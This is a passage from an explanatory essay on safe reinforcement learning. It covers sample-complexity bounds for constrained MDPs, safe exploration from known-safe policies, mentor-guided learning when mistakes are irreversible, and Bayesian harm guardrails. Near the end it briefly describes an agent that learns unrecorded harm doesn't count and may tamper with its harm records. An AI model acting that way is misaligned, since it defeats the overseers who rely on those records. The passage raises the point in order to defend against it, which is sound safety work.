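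They fixed this with what they call optimistic forgetting, which deletes recent episodes from the training data if their returns were too low. The simplest task then needed only 25 demonstrations, and the agent learned the harder one from 125. But these comparisons measure reward, not collisions, so they don't show whether deleting low-return episodes also makes the agent hit more obstacles.

Quessy and colleagues then compared two datasets, each with 100 successful runs and 100 collisions. One came from a hand-written controller and the other from an agent trained to behave in varied ways. The agent that started from the controller's data learned faster at first, but the varied data gave a larger safe set after 50 episodes of further learning, with more room to explore. The agent that generated the varied data trained for 4 million steps, and half of the resulting demonstrations were collisions,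 though in a simulator this uses only computing time.

### When the log contains little or no harm

A real log from careful operators would have few or none of those collisions. If every recorded cost is zero, a cost model trained on the log can fit it perfectly by predicting zero everywhere. LexiSafe's safety phase would then have nothing to minimise. Its penalty would also fall to zero, because the method estimates the cost from the same records. The only remaining protection would be the requirement to stay close to the behaviour policy.

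By the rule of three, 3,000 independent runs without harm show, with 95% confidence, that the policy that produced them does harm in fewer than 0.1% of runs. If each harm ends the run and depends only on the current state and action, a new policy with concentrability C does harm at most C times as often. For C = 20, the limit rises to 2%, and bringing it back to 0.1% would take 60,000 runs without harm. If the new policy takes an action that the operators never took, C is infinite and the log provides no limit.

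A handful of recorded harms helps only with similar situations. Three falls on the front stairs may teach a model to avoid the edge of those stairs, but they are little evidence about the cellar steps. Randomly dividing the three falls between training and test sets could also leave one set without any.

Labels can fill some of the gaps in historical data without a new trial. As in Bennett and colleagues' method, the owner can judge actions that nobody took in the many states the log already contains. The log doesn't include states that the owner always avoided, so for those the developer must rely on prior knowledge or decide whether new data is worth the risk of collecting it.

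## How much more data does it take to guarantee a safety limit?

Suppose the developer decides to collect new data, and the harm is easy to measure. For example, a bump sensor on the vacuum cleaner can measure the cost of each action immediately. The robot needs no oracle, but it doesn't know where its actions lead, so it has to learn a policy's average cost from experience. How much experience it needs depends on how strictly the developer wants to enforce the cost limit κ.

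Under relaxed feasibility, the PAC standard that HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues used, the returned policy may fall short of the best reward by up to ε and exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same shortfall in reward but requires the returned policy to stay within the cost limit. Safe exploration also requires every policy the agent runs during learning to stay within that limit. Each guarantee may fail with probability up to δ and limits only the expected cost.

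### The price of strict feasibility

Vaswani and colleagues worked out what the first two guarantees cost an algorithm with a simulator. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and γ the discount factor. Rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so no discounted total can exceed 1/(1−γ), which is 10 when γ = 0.9. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the algorithm needs this many samples:

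relaxed feasibility: SA / ((1−γ)³ε²)

strict feasibility: SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²).

The new symbol ζ is the Slater constant, which measures how far below the limit the safest policy stays:

ζ = κ − (the lowest expected cost of any policy).

If the limit is 1 and the robot can sit in its dock with zero cost, ζ = 1. If a toddler keeps running into the docked robot, so that even the safest policy has a cost of 0.9, ζ is only 0.1. This ζ is unrelated to the one in SPIBB, which stood for the permitted loss.

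The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for problems with no cost limit at all. A developer who can accept small violations therefore gets the limit almost for free, at least in samples. Strict feasibility multiplies the bound by

1 / ((1−γ)²ζ²),

which is the square of the largest possible total cost divided by the slack. The table shows this factor for γ = 0.9, with sample counts for 100 states, four actions and ε = 0.1. The relaxed bound for the same problem is 40 million.

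| Slack ζ | Extra factor | Samples for strict feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 40 million |
| 1 | 100 | 4 billion |
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 400 billion |

The constants in the proofs would multiply all these counts by at least several thousand, so the formulas are more useful for comparing problems than for planning an experiment. The factor disappears at ζ = 10 because the slack can only be that large if the limit is also 10, which no policy can exceed.

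Costs can't be negative, so the slack is never larger than the limit. The developers who most need a guarantee are therefore likely to have the least slack. With a limit of 0.01, the extra factor is at least a million, however safe the safest policy is. Rare costs vary less than common ones, so the real requirement may be lower than this worst-case formula implies.

### Why the learner needs a margin

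An estimate of a policy's cost always contains some error, so a policy with an estimated cost of exactly κ could easily have a true cost above the limit. To be confident of staying within the limit, the algorithm plans for a stricter one, κ − Δ, where Δ is at least as large as the error.

The margin costs some reward, and a simple mixture shows how much. At the start of each run, let the agent follow the safest policy with probability Δ/ζ and the best policy otherwise. The safest policy costs ζ less than the limit, so the mixture costs at least Δ less. It gives up at most 1/(1−γ) of reward whenever it follows the safest policy, so its expected loss is at most

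(Δ/ζ) × 1/(1−γ).

To keep this loss below ε, the margin must be no larger than ε(1−γ)ζ, and the algorithm has to estimate costs at least that precisely.

With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ζ = 0.1, the margin is 0.001, whereas relaxed feasibility allows an error of about 0.1. The estimate therefore has to be 100 times more precise. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, this takes 10,000 times as many samples.

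The algorithm doesn't need to know ζ in advance. Vaswani and colleagues show that it can estimate ζ to within a factor of two from about SA/((1−γ)³ζ²) samples, which in this example is 0.01% of the strict bound.

No algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues construct a family of problems that differ only in how likely one action is to keep the agent in one state. An algorithm has to tell these problems apart to meet the strict standard, and in the worst case this takes as many samples as the upper bound, up to constant and logarithmic factors. Slack matters in the same way for agents judged on their long-run average reward, for which *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) proves a lower bound that also grows as 1/(ε²ζ²).

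If there is no slack, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation, however much data it has. *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP* (2022) constructs problems in which only one policy is safe, and the learner has to estimate the details that determine which one.

Guaranteeing several limits at once may take even more data. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the simulator algorithm to m limits. Its relaxed bound grows in proportion to m and its strict bound in proportion to m³, so separate limits on collisions, crushed cables and noise would multiply the strict bound by 27. The cube probably isn't necessary, because an earlier algorithm by Bai and colleagues has a strict bound that grows only in proportion to m, though with one more factor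 of 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.9, the older bound is lower once there are four or more limits.

### Learning without a simulator

A simulator can place the robot at the top of the stairs as often as the algorithm likes, but a real robot has to drive there. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, show that this adds surprisingly little. For episodes of H steps, their algorithm needs about

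relaxed feasibility: SAH³/ε² episodes

strict feasibility: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²) episodes.

H now plays the part of 1/(1−γ), and the extra factor is (H/ζ)². Both bounds match the corresponding lower bounds up to logarithms.

The algorithm builds a model of the environment from the agent's experience. It overestimates the reward of rarely tried actions and underestimates their cost, which gives the agent a reason to try them. For strict feasibility, it also plans with a margin of ζε/(2H) below the limit, the same form as the earlier margin.

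Underestimating the cost of unfamiliar actions helps the agent learn about them, but it can lead the agent into harm. The strict guarantee applies only to the returned policy, which follows one of the training policies, chosen at random at the start of each run. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and the agent trained for 1,000 episodes with policies that have a cost of 20 and 9,000 with policies that have a cost of 8. The average is 9.2, so the returned policy meets the limit, even though one run in ten uses a policy with twice the allowed cost.

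Since the returned policy averages over all K training policies, the guarantee caps their total expected cost at K × κ, but it doesn't keep any particular episode within the limit.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

As in Heaven or Hell, an agent that knows nothing can't explore safely. *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2024) notes that this holds even when the agent faces the same decision in every round. Without further assumptions, no algorithm can guarantee both safety in every round and regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds. The usual remedy is to give the agent a policy π₀ that is known to be strictly safe, such as doing nothing.

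An agent with a safe policy whose expected cost is below the limit can try unknown policies some of the time and still meet the limit in expectation. Suppose the limit is 10, the safe policy has an expected cost of 4, and no run can have a cost above 100. The agent can follow a completely unknown policy in one run out of 16 and the safe policy in the rest. Even if every run of the unknown policy has a cost of 100, the expected cost per run is 100/16 + 4 × 15/16 = 10.

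Liu and colleagues' 2021 algorithm, OptPess-LP, uses the slack more cautiously. Before each episode it does the following.

1. Estimate the transitions, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes. Attach an uncertainty to each estimate that shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action in that state.
2. Add a multiple of the uncertainty to every cost. This gives a pessimistic cost for each policy.
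3. If the pessimistic cost of π₀ is above the midpoint between its true cost and the limit, run π₀ again.
4. Otherwise, find all policies with a pessimistic cost within the limit.
5. Add a larger multiple of the uncertainty to every reward, and run the policy from step 4 that looks best.

At first the agent knows so little that even π₀ has a pessimistic cost above the limit, so it keeps running π₀. If π₀ means staying in the dock, the robot learns only about the dock, but that is enough to lower the pessimistic cost of π₀. Policies that occasionally depart from π₀ then also meet the limit. The optimistic rewards make the agent choose the departures it knows least about, and what it learns from them allows larger ones.

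With probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP never runs a policy that breaks the limit. Its regret still grows roughly as √K over K episodes, but the leading term is H/ζ₀ times larger than for earlier algorithms whose violations also grew as √K. Here H is the number of steps per episode and ζ₀ is the slack of π₀. In the example above, with 100 steps per episode and a slack of 6, that factor is about 17.

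The agent may also follow π₀ for a very long time before it tries any other policy. The bound on this phase is proportional to H⁴S³A divided by ζ₀ or ζ₀², whichever is smaller. In the example, with 100 states and four actions, the bound is 67 trillion episodes. Real problems are unlikely to take that long, but the formula shows that a safer starting policy can shorten this phase, even if it earns very little reward.

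*Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety* (Ni and Kamgarpour, 2026) converts the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE+, a 2025 algorithm, into the same terms as the simulator bounds. The last column below again uses 100 states, four actions, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a slack of 1.

| Guarantee | Samples, without constants and logarithms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Small violations allowed (simulator) | SA / ((1−γ)³ε²) | 40 million |
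| Returned policy obeys the limit (simulator) | SA / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ²) | 4 billion |
| Every policy obeys the limit (DOPE+) | S²A / ((1−γ)⁶ε²ζ₀²) | 4 trillion |
| Every policy obeys the limit (OptPess-LP) | S³A / ((1−γ)⁷ε²ζ₀²) | 4 quadrillion |

The lower bound shows that strict feasibility needs extra samples. The thousandfold gap between the second and third rows does not measure how much extra data safe exploration needs, though, because the last two rows are only upper bounds. Liu, Li and Yang trace part of the excess in the bounds for OptPess-LP and DOPE, the predecessor of DOPE+, to a loose step in the proofs.

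There is also evidence that an agent can stay safe during training with little extra data. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) studies an agent that explores before it is given a reward, then has to find a good policy for whatever reward and constraint it receives. The method starts from a known safe policy and always explores the policy it is least certain about among those it can show to be safe. With high probability, it never breaks the safety limit during exploration, and it needs as many samples as the best methods without a limit, up to constant factors.

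An agent can learn about policies it isn't allowed to run on their own by mixing them with safe ones. In the example where the agent uses the unknown policy in one run out of 16, its uncertainty about the mixture is at least a sixteenth of its uncertainty about the unknown policy. So once the agent is nearly certain about every safe mixture, it can't be very uncertain about the unknown policy either. The comparison makes safety look somewhat better, because an agent that has to prepare for any reward needs a lot of data even without a safety limit.

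All of these guarantees allow the one-in-16 gamble, since they limit only the expected cost. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses it explicitly. The paper's algorithm balances several goals, such as speed and energy use. In its first episode, it follows the known safe policy with a probability calculated as above, and otherwise takes random actions. With the numbers in the example, "zero constraint violation" would allow a 6% chance that the first episode is entirely random and costs up to ten times the limit.

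### When nobody knows a safe policy

Sometimes a developer knows a safe policy but not exactly how safe it is. The agent can then run it repeatedly until the average cost is clearly below the limit. Li and colleagues prove that with high probability this takes at most

1 + 8H² ln(4nK/δ)/ζ₀²

episodes, where n is the number of limits and K the planned number of episodes. For one limit, ten steps per episode, a slack of 1, a million planned episodes and δ = 0.05, that is about 14,600 episodes, and all of them are safe.

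If nobody knows a safe policy, the agent has to find one, and it may break the limits while it searches. Li and colleagues confine these violations to an estimation phase in which two learning algorithms work against each other. One chooses policies to stay further below the limits, while the other puts more weight on whichever limits the agent is closest to breaking. The phase ends when the agent's total margin below each limit is too large to be luck. The agent then uses a random mixture of all the policies it has tried as its safe policy, and from then on, with high probability, it never runs a policy that breaks a limit.

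The total violation is at most H times the number of episodes in the estimation phase, no matter how long the agent runs afterwards. This bound applies to the unsigned sum, unlike the one for "bounded" violation in Liu and colleagues' 2021 paper.

A constant can still be very large. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound on the length of the estimation phase is (H⁴S²A + nH²)/ζ². With ten steps (H), 100 states (S), four actions (A) and a slack (ζ) of 1, the bound is about 400 million episodes, any of which may break the limit. A developer who can name a safe policy at the start can replace these with 14,600 safe episodes.

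Li and colleagues' results also cover limits on single steps, which suit harms such as overheating. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) studies such limits, where staying under the limit at one step can't make up for exceeding it at another. It allows violations during exploration but requires the total violation to grow more slowly than the number of episodes.

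### Transfer from related tasks

A developer may be able to get the safe policy and much of the other information from a simulator. Ni and Kamgarpour study constrained meta-learning, in which an agent trains on many related tasks and then must learn a new one quickly and safely. A robot vacuum could practise in thousands of simulated homes, where a fall does no damage, before it enters a real one.

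During training, the algorithm draws tasks at random and keeps a set of representatives such that nearly every task is close to one of them. It learns a good policy for each representative and one cautious policy that is safe for all of them. This assumes that some policy is safe, by a margin, on every possible task.

On the new task, the agent begins with the cautious policy. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward and mixes in a little of it. If the rewards and costs match the predictions, the agent gradually raises the candidate's share until it uses the candidate almost all the time. If they differ by more than chance and the permitted error can explain, it drops the candidate and tries the next one. With high probability, every mixture the agent runs stays within the limit.

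The number of samples on the new task is about

M / ((1−γ)⁵ε²ζ₀²),

where M is the number of representatives needed and ζ₀ is the margin of the cautious policy. Ni and Kamgarpour prove a matching lower bound. Compared with DOPE+, M takes the place of S²A/(1−γ), so the number of states no longer matters, only how varied the tasks are.

Transfer reduces the bound only if the tasks vary little, though. Each task must be within about ζ₀ε(1−γ)³ of a representative, which is 0.0001 with the numbers used above. If the tasks differ in one quantity, such as how slippery the floor is, and its values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, covering them takes roughly 10,000 representatives. The corresponding factor for DOPE+ is 400,000, so transfer reduces the bound by a factor of about 40. If the tasks differ in two such quantities, covering them takes about 100 million representatives, and the bound for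 learning from scratch is smaller.

Ni and Kamgarpour's experiment is in the favourable range. An agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid to a goal while limiting its time in unsafe squares, and the tasks differ only in how often a move goes in a random direction. The best route is a shortcut between the unsafe squares when there is little randomness, and follows the edge of the grid when there is more. A policy that is safe at the highest level of randomness is safe at all the others, so the cautious policy was easy to find. On ten new tasks, their method and three alternatives all stayed within the limit, and their method had about half the regret of the best alternative.

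All four methods started from the same cautious policy, so the experiment measures how much transfer speeds up learning but does not test whether that policy is safe. The guarantee also requires the new task to come from the same distribution as the training tasks. If none of the simulated homes had stairs, the proof does not guarantee that the cautious policy will stop at the top of a real staircase.

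## Can an agent learn safely when one mistake is irreversible?

A limit on average harm does little to protect a robot that a single fall down the stairs could destroy. Most of the guarantees so far also assume that the robot restarts somewhere safe after every run. Without resets or outside information, an agent in the Heaven or Hell problem can only guess which choice leads to Heaven.

*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) studies multichain environments, in which an agent can get stuck in one region and be unable to reach a better one, for example after descending a slope too steep to climb back up. Nearly every real system with irrevocable decisions is multichain. The paper's learning methods require the agent to know in advance which states it can reach from which others, but a robot that has never seen a staircase doesn't have this knowledge.

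### A mentor who shows what to do

Plaut and colleagues let the agent ask a mentor at any step to show what the mentor would do in its place. Nobody resets the agent, and it never finds out how risky its own actions were. It learns only from what the mentor does.

The agent must meet two requirements as the number of steps T grows. Its total chance of catastrophe must approach the mentor's (the product objective described earlier), and the share of steps on which it asks the mentor for help must fall to zero. Meeting both is difficult, though the agent could meet the first alone by always asking and the second alone by never asking.

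### Why a perfect mentor may not be enough

In general, an agent can't learn safely when one mistake is irreversible. Plaut and colleagues prove that if an algorithm asks a mentor for help on a share of steps that shrinks toward zero, its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100% in the worst case, even if the mentor would never cause one.

In the proof, each state is a random point on a line from 0 to 1, and the agent has two possible actions. The proof divides the line into equal sections. In each section, one action has no risk, while the other has a small risk that peaks in the middle of the section and falls to zero at its edges. A separate coin flip decides which action is safe in each section, so an answer about one section gives the agent no information about the others. If there are many more sections than questions asked, the agent has to guess in most sections, and about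 half of its guesses are wrong.

Each wrong guess is nearly harmless, but the agent makes many of them. Suppose the agent runs for a million steps and asks 1,000 questions, the line has 10,000 sections, and the wrong action has a peak risk of one in 20,000. The agent never asks about at least 9,000 of the sections, so it takes the wrong action about 450,000 times, at an average risk of one in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving is about one in 77,000.

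The agent's chance of survival depends on the number of sections. In the proof, risk can rise only at a limited rate along the line, so narrower sections have lower peaks. With a million sections, the agent in this example would survive about 88% of the time. But if the questions become rare enough relative to the steps, some intermediate number of sections always makes catastrophe nearly certain. Knowing every state in advance, or how fast the risk can rise, doesn't help the agent.

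### Two conditions that make it possible

In that example, the mentor could be following any of 2^10,000 patterns of behaviour. Real mentors are usually more predictable. If the owner stops the robot whenever it is within a certain distance of the stairs, the robot can use the owner's answer at one distance to predict some of the others.

Plaut and colleagues therefore assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class with a finite VC dimension d, the measure of complexity used earlier for harm models. They also assume that the states are not too concentrated: no region is more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under a fixed distribution, such as a uniform one. Without this second assumption, an adversary could keep choosing distances closer and closer to the owner's cutoff and make the learner wrong every time, even though the stair rules have a VC dimension of only 1. If an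 adversary can choose the states freely, the class must instead have a finite Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best possible learner.

The other condition is local generalization, which requires that an action the mentor takes in one state is nearly as safe in similar states. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s, and let π(s) be the mentor's action there. For any two states s and s′,

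|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L × distance(s, s′).

If L is 0.01 per centimetre, an agent that copies what the mentor did two centimetres away adds at most two percentage points of risk.

Neither condition is enough alone. The example with 10,000 sections satisfies local generalization, because the risk rises gradually, but the mentor's behaviour is too complicated to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that when every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, no algorithm can guarantee safety without asking too often, even if the mentor's policy is simple and the states are well spread out.

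### Ask when the state is unfamiliar

The algorithm in the follow-up by Plaut and colleagues combines an ordinary learner with a test for unfamiliar states. At each step it does the following.

1. Take a weighted vote among candidate mentor policies and draw an action in proportion to the votes.
2. Among the answers stored from unfamiliar states, find the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
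3. If that state is more than a distance ε away, ask the mentor, copy the answer and store it. Otherwise, take the action from the vote.
4. On a small random share of steps, ask the mentor in any case, and reduce the weight of every candidate that predicted the wrong action.

In step 2, the agent compares its current situation only with stored examples of the action it is considering. Suppose the vote favours rolling forward at the top of the stairs, where the mentor has only ever stopped. The nearest example of rolling forward may be a metre back, so the agent asks the mentor, even though it has plenty of stored answers from the landing.

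The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance test limits how dangerous each one is. The extra risk over the whole run is therefore at most L × ε × the expected number of mistakes. A smaller ε makes each mistake less dangerous but requires more questions, because covering an n-dimensional space takes about (1/ε)^n stored answers.

Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)). The number of questions then grows as

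T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)).

With one dimension and a million steps, ε is 0.001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent asks roughly 32,000 questions and makes roughly 32 mistakes. Each mistake adds at most 0.001 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most about 3%. With this choice of ε, the bound on the extra risk always equals the share of steps on which the agent asks a question.

| Dimensions n | Questions in a million steps | Share of steps, and extra risk | The same for a billion steps |
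|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | 3% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 100,000 | 10% | 3% |
| 10 | 530,000 | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 930,000 | 93% | 90% |

These figures understate the risk. The full bound multiplies them by L, d and a logarithm that is about 14 for a million steps, so the bound can be over 40% even in one dimension.

Over a million steps, the earlier paper's bound on questions, T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), would give 100,000 at n = 1 and 720,000 at n = 10. The newer analysis also lets a developer reduce risk by allowing more questions. In one dimension, 100,000 questions and an ε of 0.00001 reduce the extra risk from 3% to about 0.01%. In ten dimensions, the bound on extra risk is still 28% even with 900,000 questions.

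A robot's camera image has thousands of dimensions, so at this rate the robot would ask the mentor for help at almost every step. The guarantee is useful only if a few quantities, such as speed and distance from an edge, determine what is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that historical records could greatly reduce the number of questions, because the mentor would not have to cover the whole space.

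### From survival to reward

An agent can survive by staying in its dock without doing anything useful. The follow-up therefore extends the result from survival to reward, in multichain MDPs that may have infinitely many states. Regret is now the total reward the mentor would earn from the same starting point, minus the total reward the agent earns.

The algorithm stays the same, but local generalization must now apply to transitions. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a nearby state, each possible next state must be almost as likely as if the agent had taken the action the mentor would take in the agent's actual state.

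The proof splits the regret into two parts, the reward the agent loses by taking worse actions than the mentor would in the states the agent reaches, and the reward it loses by reaching worse states. To bound the second part, Plaut and colleagues treat a departure from the mentor's path as though it were a catastrophe. After a departure, the agent can lose at most one unit of reward per step, so the expected loss is at most T times the chance of departing. For a million steps in one dimension, this bound is about 32,000 units out of a possible million, again without constants.

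The agent doesn't observe rewards either, so it is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as the mentor. If the owner cleans half the house and stops, the robot may learn to do the same.

### Lists of hypotheses

In Bayesian methods, the agent starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible explanation of its environment, and updates these probabilities as it learns. These methods need no measure of distance, but the agent's safety then depends on what the prior contains.

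*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a finite list of N equally likely hypotheses. Each one specifies both how the environment works and how the mentor behaves, and one of them must be exactly right. The mentor must never take an action that reduces the best long-run reward still available, which Kosoy calls entering a trap. In every state, the mentor must also take an optimal action with more than some minimum probability.

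The agent periodically draws a hypothesis at random, according to its current beliefs, and follows the policy that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in that state. If one does, the agent lets the mentor decide. Otherwise the action must be safe, because the mentor might take it and the mentor never enters a trap. The agent drops any hypothesis that becomes too unlikely, so it gradually needs less help.

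This agent can do better than its mentor. An owner who wanders around the house safely but inefficiently is a good enough mentor, as long as they sometimes make the best move.

The number of requests for help grows only as the fourth root of the horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. For a horizon of a million, the fourth root is about 32. But the bound also has a factor that grows faster than N^1.5, where N is the number of hypotheses. With four actions and a 10% chance that the mentor acts optimally, the bound is about 13,500 requests for ten hypotheses and about 720,000 for 100, leaving out a constant.

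The guarantee on reward is weaker than it appears from these figures. If the largest possible regret is 1, the worst-case bound for ten hypotheses at this horizon is at least 2.4, again without the constant. This guarantees nothing, because regret can never exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take a horizon of over 300 billion steps.

### Pessimism about new events

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider an infinite list of world models, such as every environment that a computer program could simulate. The agent keeps the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

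Such an agent would explore very little, so it also has a mentor. At each step, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs. The agent lets the mentor act if the mentor's performance in that world would exceed the agent's own worst-case estimate by more than a random margin, or if every option has a worst-case value of zero.

The main theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Suppose the event is a fall down the stairs. Along with the true world, the prior contains a twin that behaves identically until the first fall and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No evidence can separate the two before a fall happens, so if β is close enough to 1, the twin stays among the worlds the agent considers. Any plan that causes a fall is then worthless in the worst case, and the agent either finds another plan or asks. The chance that it ever causes the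 first fall is at most

(1 − β) / w,

where w is the twin's prior probability. Nobody has to describe a fall to the agent. The prior only has to include programs complex enough to recognise one.

But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the twin's prior probability is one in 100,000, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. Letting the mentor make every decision at first would help, because the true world and its twin both become more probable as other models fail. If the twin's probability rises to 0.5%, a β of 99.995% is enough.

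The protection applies to every unprecedented event of this kind, including good ones, but the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action worth 1 and an action worth 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better action more than half the time.

It has been proven that the agent's reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that its probability of asking the mentor for help falls to zero, but not how soon. This doesn't put a finite bound on the number of questions. If the probability fell as 1/t, for example, the expected number of questions would keep growing forever. The agent also can't be computed unless its set of models is very simple.

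An agent with a better predictor would still need this caution. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) notes that Cohen and Hutter's approach relies on uncertainty that even an ideal learner must keep about its environment.

### Bounding the harm of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a prior to build a guardrail, which blocks an action if its estimated probability of harm is too high. The agent still has many theories about the world, one of them true. Averaging their estimates could hide a danger if the true theory is in the minority. Using only the theory that gives the highest probability of harm would be safe but block nearly everything, because almost every action is harmful under some theory.

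The compromise is to use only plausible theories. The guardrail ranks the theories by probability and keeps each one that makes up at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest estimate of harm among these theories. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ this estimate never falls below the true probability of harm, however the agent gathers its data.

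Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail in a game with ten actions and 1,024 equally likely theories about their rewards. The game explodes if a reward is too high, which imitates a conflict between profit and safety. For 95% confidence, α has to be below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α near 1, explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail did about as well as averaging the theories, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the guarantee is worth the lost reward.

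The limit on each action's risk also has to be very low, because the risks compound. If each action has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, an agent that takes 25 actions has a 93% chance of causing at least one.

This method needs no mentor, but it needs data about harm. Bengio and colleagues leave the source of those data to future work. They suggest that a mentor could help reduce excessive caution by demonstrating which actions are harmless.

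| Method | What must be right in advance | Help needed |
|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | The class of mentor policies and the measure of similarity | About T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) questions |
| Kosoy | A finite list with the true environment and mentor on it | Grows as the fourth root of the horizon, but steeply with the length of the list |
| Cohen and Hutter | A prior that includes the true world, its twins and the true mentor | Becomes rare eventually, with no bound on the total |
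| Bengio and colleagues | A prior that gives the true theory enough weight | No mentor, but informative data about harm |

### When the mentor is wrong

The mentor's mistakes affect each method differently. Plaut and colleagues' agent stores a wrong answer and may reuse it in every state within a distance ε. Kosoy's agent assumes that anything the mentor might do is safe, so one trap in the mentor's habits undermines all of its reasoning. Once the mentor causes a fall, there is a precedent, and Cohen and Hutter's theorem no longer protects against the agent causing another.

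Plaut and colleagues' guarantee becomes trivial if the mentor is dangerous. They therefore suggest that if no one can do a high-stakes task almost perfectly safely, it may be better not to use an agent for it.

Still, there is a good reason to ask people to demonstrate actions instead of approving them. Cohen and Hutter point out that a supervisor may not recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, but would be unlikely to carry one out on their own. For example, a robot's owner might approve a clever shortcut past the stairs without seeing the danger, but would probably never think of it while steering the robot.

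Answering 530,000 questions at ten seconds each would take 61 days without a break, and the answers have to arrive before the robot acts.

### When similarity is hard to measure

Local generalization depends on how the agent represents its situation. In an example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually have a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, a representation that recorded only size would put two spots with very different risks next to each other. A better representation would place them far apart, but building it would require knowing about the jump.

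The agent needs only the distance to the nearest relevant answer, not the full representation or the value of L. But the proof requires that distance to be exact. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and building one remains an open problem.

If the robot wrongly treats two similar floors as different, it asks an unnecessary question, but if it treats wet tiles as dry because its camera can't tell them apart, it goes ahead without asking. I think this second error is the most serious practical weakness of the approach, because the agent fails to ask when it needs help.

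The Bayesian methods don't measure distance, but their priors must contain the same knowledge in another form. If every hypothesis on Kosoy's list treats wet and dry tiles alike, the agent will make the same mistake with the same confidence.

### When harm begins long before it shows

Xie and colleagues point out that an agent may not know it has done something irreversible. A person can see that an object has fallen off a table, but other damage is invisible at first. For example, the vacuum cleaner might cross a cable every day and wear away a little of the insulation, until a year later the cable starts a fire.

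If the mentor knows about the wear, it will steer around the cable, and the agent can learn to do the same without ever seeing a fire. But if the mentor doesn't know and crosses the cable, the agent will copy it and have zero regret relative to the mentor, even when the house burns down.

Cohen and Hutter's theorem covers catastrophes that nobody recognises immediately. The event can be the crossing that finally wears through the insulation, as long as a program in the allowed class could identify it from the robot's history. The agent doesn't have to know which program that is, but it must give enough prior probability to a world in which hundreds of crossings seem harmless and then that one is disastrous.

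Delayed harm is also a problem for methods that learn from records. Until the fire, a theory in which the cable is wearing out fits the records exactly as well as one in which it isn't, no matter how many records there are. The prior therefore determines whether the guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' work keeps the first theory.

Records can also fail by missing a harm. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm happens with one that predicts when someone records it. Their predictions match while the records are accurate. At the first unrecorded harm, the data start to favour the second theory, which is wrong, and an agent that relies on it may learn that unrecorded harm doesn't count. A small enough α probably keeps both theories under consideration until then. The guardrail can then block an attempt to tamper with the records, but only if the true theory counts tampering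 itself as harm.

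## When is risk in data collection worth taking to reduce risk in deployment?

When old records contain too few examples of harm and no mentor knows the answers, a developer can let the agent learn by trial and error. For example, a few prototype vacuum cleaners would break vases this month so that thousands of later ones break fewer. A simple calculation shows when this is worth the risk.

### A simple cost model

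Let n be the number of labels, c the price of each, T the number of decisions the agent will make after deployment, and D the damage from one harm. Suppose the share of later decisions that end in harm is a/n, where a is larger for rules that are harder to learn. Error fell at this rate in the earlier formula for randomly chosen labels. The total cost is

cn + TDa/n.

The first term rises with n and the second falls. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, at

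n = √(TDa/c).

With c = 1, D = 10,000, T = 1,000,000 and a = 10, the developer should buy about 316,000 labels and expect about 32 harms in deployment.

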